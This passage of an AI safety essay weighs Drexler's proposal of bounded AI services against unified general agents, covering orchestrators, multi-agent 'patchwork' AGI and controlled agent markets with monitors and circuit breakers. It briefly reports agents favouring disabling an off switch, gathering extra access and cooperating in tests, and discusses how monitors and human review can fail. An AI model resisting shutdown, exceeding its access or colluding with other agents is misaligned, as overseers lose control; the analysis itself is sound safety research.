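Dividing up a task can also make performance worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, giving both the same tools and the same amount of computing. The best kind of team did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning game in which each step depended on the last. Team members have to summarise what they know for one another and lose details when they do, much as Ngo's essay-writing services would.

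Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. This counts against premise 4, because general models keep improving. The threshold is only a rough guide, however, because the statistical model behind it explains little more than a third of the variation in performance.

### Where the general intelligence ends up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises an objection to Drexler's services similar to Ngo's. He expects that if developers divide intelligence among separate services, either the services will miss the core of intelligence and not matter much, or one of them will have so much general intelligence that making it safe is as hard as the original problem.

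The orchestrator, the program or model that decides which component runs next and what it receives, seems the most likely source of risk. For an unfamiliar task, it has to interpret the goal, divide up the work and detect results that make no sense. Ngo expects that training it would require long episodes so that it could learn to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals, it could use all the other components to pursue them.

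One experiment seems to show that an orchestrator can be quite limited. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to call other models and tools. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on many subjects, while GPT-5 scored 35.1% and cost more to run.

But GPT-5 was also one of the orchestrator's tools, and on another test the orchestrator called it in about 40% of its steps. The general intelligence had moved from the centre of the system to one of its parts, which is still what Soares predicted. Su and colleagues rewarded the orchestrator for solving the whole task cheaply and in the way the user preferred, so training favoured choices that led to those outcomes. This kind of training can produce goal-directed behaviour nobody intended. But the tasks had checkable answers and ended after at most 50 turns, so the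 training did little to encourage long-term aims.

Ordinary code can be the orchestrator too. Belcak and colleagues describe systems in which a handwritten program calls each language model in turn. No component has to understand the whole task, because a person understood it when writing the program. This can work for a company that processes the same kind of insurance claim every day, but a company that wants help with whatever problem comes up next would need a general model to write a new program each time, and that model would have to understand the task.

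Soares's objection is therefore right about open-ended work but not about procedures that people can write down in advance. Its last step, that a component with general intelligence is a dangerous agent, is also less certain than the rest, because such a component may not choose its outputs for their effects. Bengio's Predictor, for example, is meant to be general without choosing outputs that way.

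### Drexler's changing reply

In 2019, Drexler argued that unified agents would offer no compelling value because AI services could do the same work. In his view, combining every ability in one agent would hide the complexity of the tasks without removing it. People could also supervise how AI was used in the world without approving each step of basic research, so oversight would not have to slow everything down.

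Critics asked what would stop someone from connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connecting both to the internet. Each service could be bounded, with the planner working for an hour and the other service doing one step at a time, but a plan to cure cancer might still include deceiving people who would object to it. The dangerous aim would then be in the plan rather than in either service. This is an improvement because people can review a plan, but it helps only if they read the plan and reject it.

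Drexler reviewed the report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and made some large concessions. Language models had shown that one system could provide many services, which significantly but not decisively weakened the argument from complexity. General agents might be easier to build than Drexler had thought. A language model could also play the part of an AI planning world conquest if someone prompted it to.

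Drexler still held that a single powerful agent would be riskier and harder to develop than an equally capable arrangement of agents with limited tasks. But those agents could now be general models, which are easy to adapt to particular jobs. Their roles would be narrow, but they would have broader knowledge than the specialists in the 2015 scheme.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* (Drexler, 2026) extends this to superintelligence. It proposes organising AI systems the way people already organise large projects. If a city wanted protection from floods, several AI systems would compete to propose plans, and others would look for faults in them. People would choose a plan with AI advice. Specialised systems would then carry out separate tasks with fixed budgets and limited authority, while others monitored the results. The individual systems could have any level of intelligence, because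 safety would come from the structure, in which "no component is critical".

This answers Soares by accepting that the parts may be highly intelligent but denying that each must be trustworthy. It also abandons much of the original argument for narrow parts, leaving a position closer to Leveson's view that safety is a property of the whole system.

Drexler also claims that bounded tasks do not encourage a system to gather resources or protect itself, because deadlines and budgets reward using less. This claim is too strong, since the heating repair that favoured disabling the off switch was a bounded task, and so were the security tests in which OpenAI's agents gathered extra access.

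Drexler expects competing roles to prevent collusion among the parts. The agents in OpenAI's tests cooperated, which shows that separating agents is harder than it looks, but this doesn't refute Drexler's plan because the tests didn't follow it. Critics and monitors may also make the same errors as the systems they check, just as different language models often share errors. The people who choose between plans will be slow, so Gwern's argument about profit applies here too.

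### General models in late 2026

Events since 2019 have favoured general models more than Drexler first expected. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae (2026). In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general language models control of a simulated humanoid, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at a range of tasks. In December, Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics. Nobody has assembled a set of narrow programs that can do all of this.

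Yet developers usually combine a general model with tools, memory, fixed workflows and other models, and Drexler argues that such compound systems have become dominant. His description of how companies use AI is fair, but it only weakly supports premise 4, because a general model usually handles the hardest tasks in these systems.

Narrow parts can also check a model's work, as the mathematical result illustrates. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. A proof checker follows explicit rules and could never have found the proof, but it can verify one, so nobody has to trust the model that found it. Drexler hopes to extend this to software by having AI systems write programs together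 with proofs that the programs work.

Like a guard, a proof checker works only where people can state the requirements exactly, which they can do for a theorem but not for a business strategy. Narrow components can therefore do a large share of routine work and verify some of the hardest work, but difficult open-ended tasks still seem to need a general model.

### General ability that none of the parts has

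Suppose premise 4 were true after all. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) considers what this might look like, arguing that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. *Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) even recommends systems of specialised agents as a way to reach AGI.

To produce a financial report, for example, one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third runs calculations on them. An orchestrator divides the work and combines the results, so the group can produce an analysis that no member could produce alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect economic pressure to create many such groups, because a leading general model is needlessly expensive for most tasks. Shared communication standards make the groups easier to form by letting agents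 find and use one another's skills.

General ability could develop gradually in this way, or appear suddenly when someone introduced a better orchestrator. It might also develop without an orchestrator, since agents could hire each other directly. People might supply missing skills by doing small jobs for the group without knowing what the jobs were for. Tests of individual agents would not detect the change. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups can solve and looking for clusters of agents that keep working closely together.

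This creates a tension in the argument for narrow parts, because a system as limited as its parts could not do everything people want from a general model. Suppose a company says its system is safe because no component can both find flaws in software and write persuasive messages. If the system can replace a general model in an ordinary office, the system as a whole must be able to do both. The better premise 4 holds, the less we can infer about the system from the limits of its parts.

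Some limits on components also limit the whole system. If no component has a particular kind of knowledge, and the system can neither work it out nor look it up, the whole system lacks it too. A company could leave out virology, for example, and still have a system that was useful for nearly everything else. Restrictions on how components connect also continue to limit the system as the components become more capable, provided the restrictions are not bypassed.

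Tomašev and colleagues focus on how agents are connected. They propose having agents work in a controlled market, separate from the open internet and critical infrastructure. Agents that run code would have to go through a monitored gateway to reach those that hold data. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop activity if it grew unusually fast, much as a stock exchange pauses trading in a crash. Every agent would have an identity linking it to a legally responsible owner.

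A system made up of multiple agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can observe and regulate messages between agents more easily than the internal workings of one large model. This advantage comes from composition and doesn't depend on the agents being narrow.

Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge serious problems with the market. It is useful only if it affects the outside world, but anything that lets it do so could also let it cause harm. People could check important outputs before release, but a very capable system might produce too many to check, or manipulate the people checking them. Safety checks would also make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones, so the market would have to reward safety directly. Nobody yet has a tested design that solves all these problems, and they recommend starting with prototypes for narrow, well-defined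 uses.
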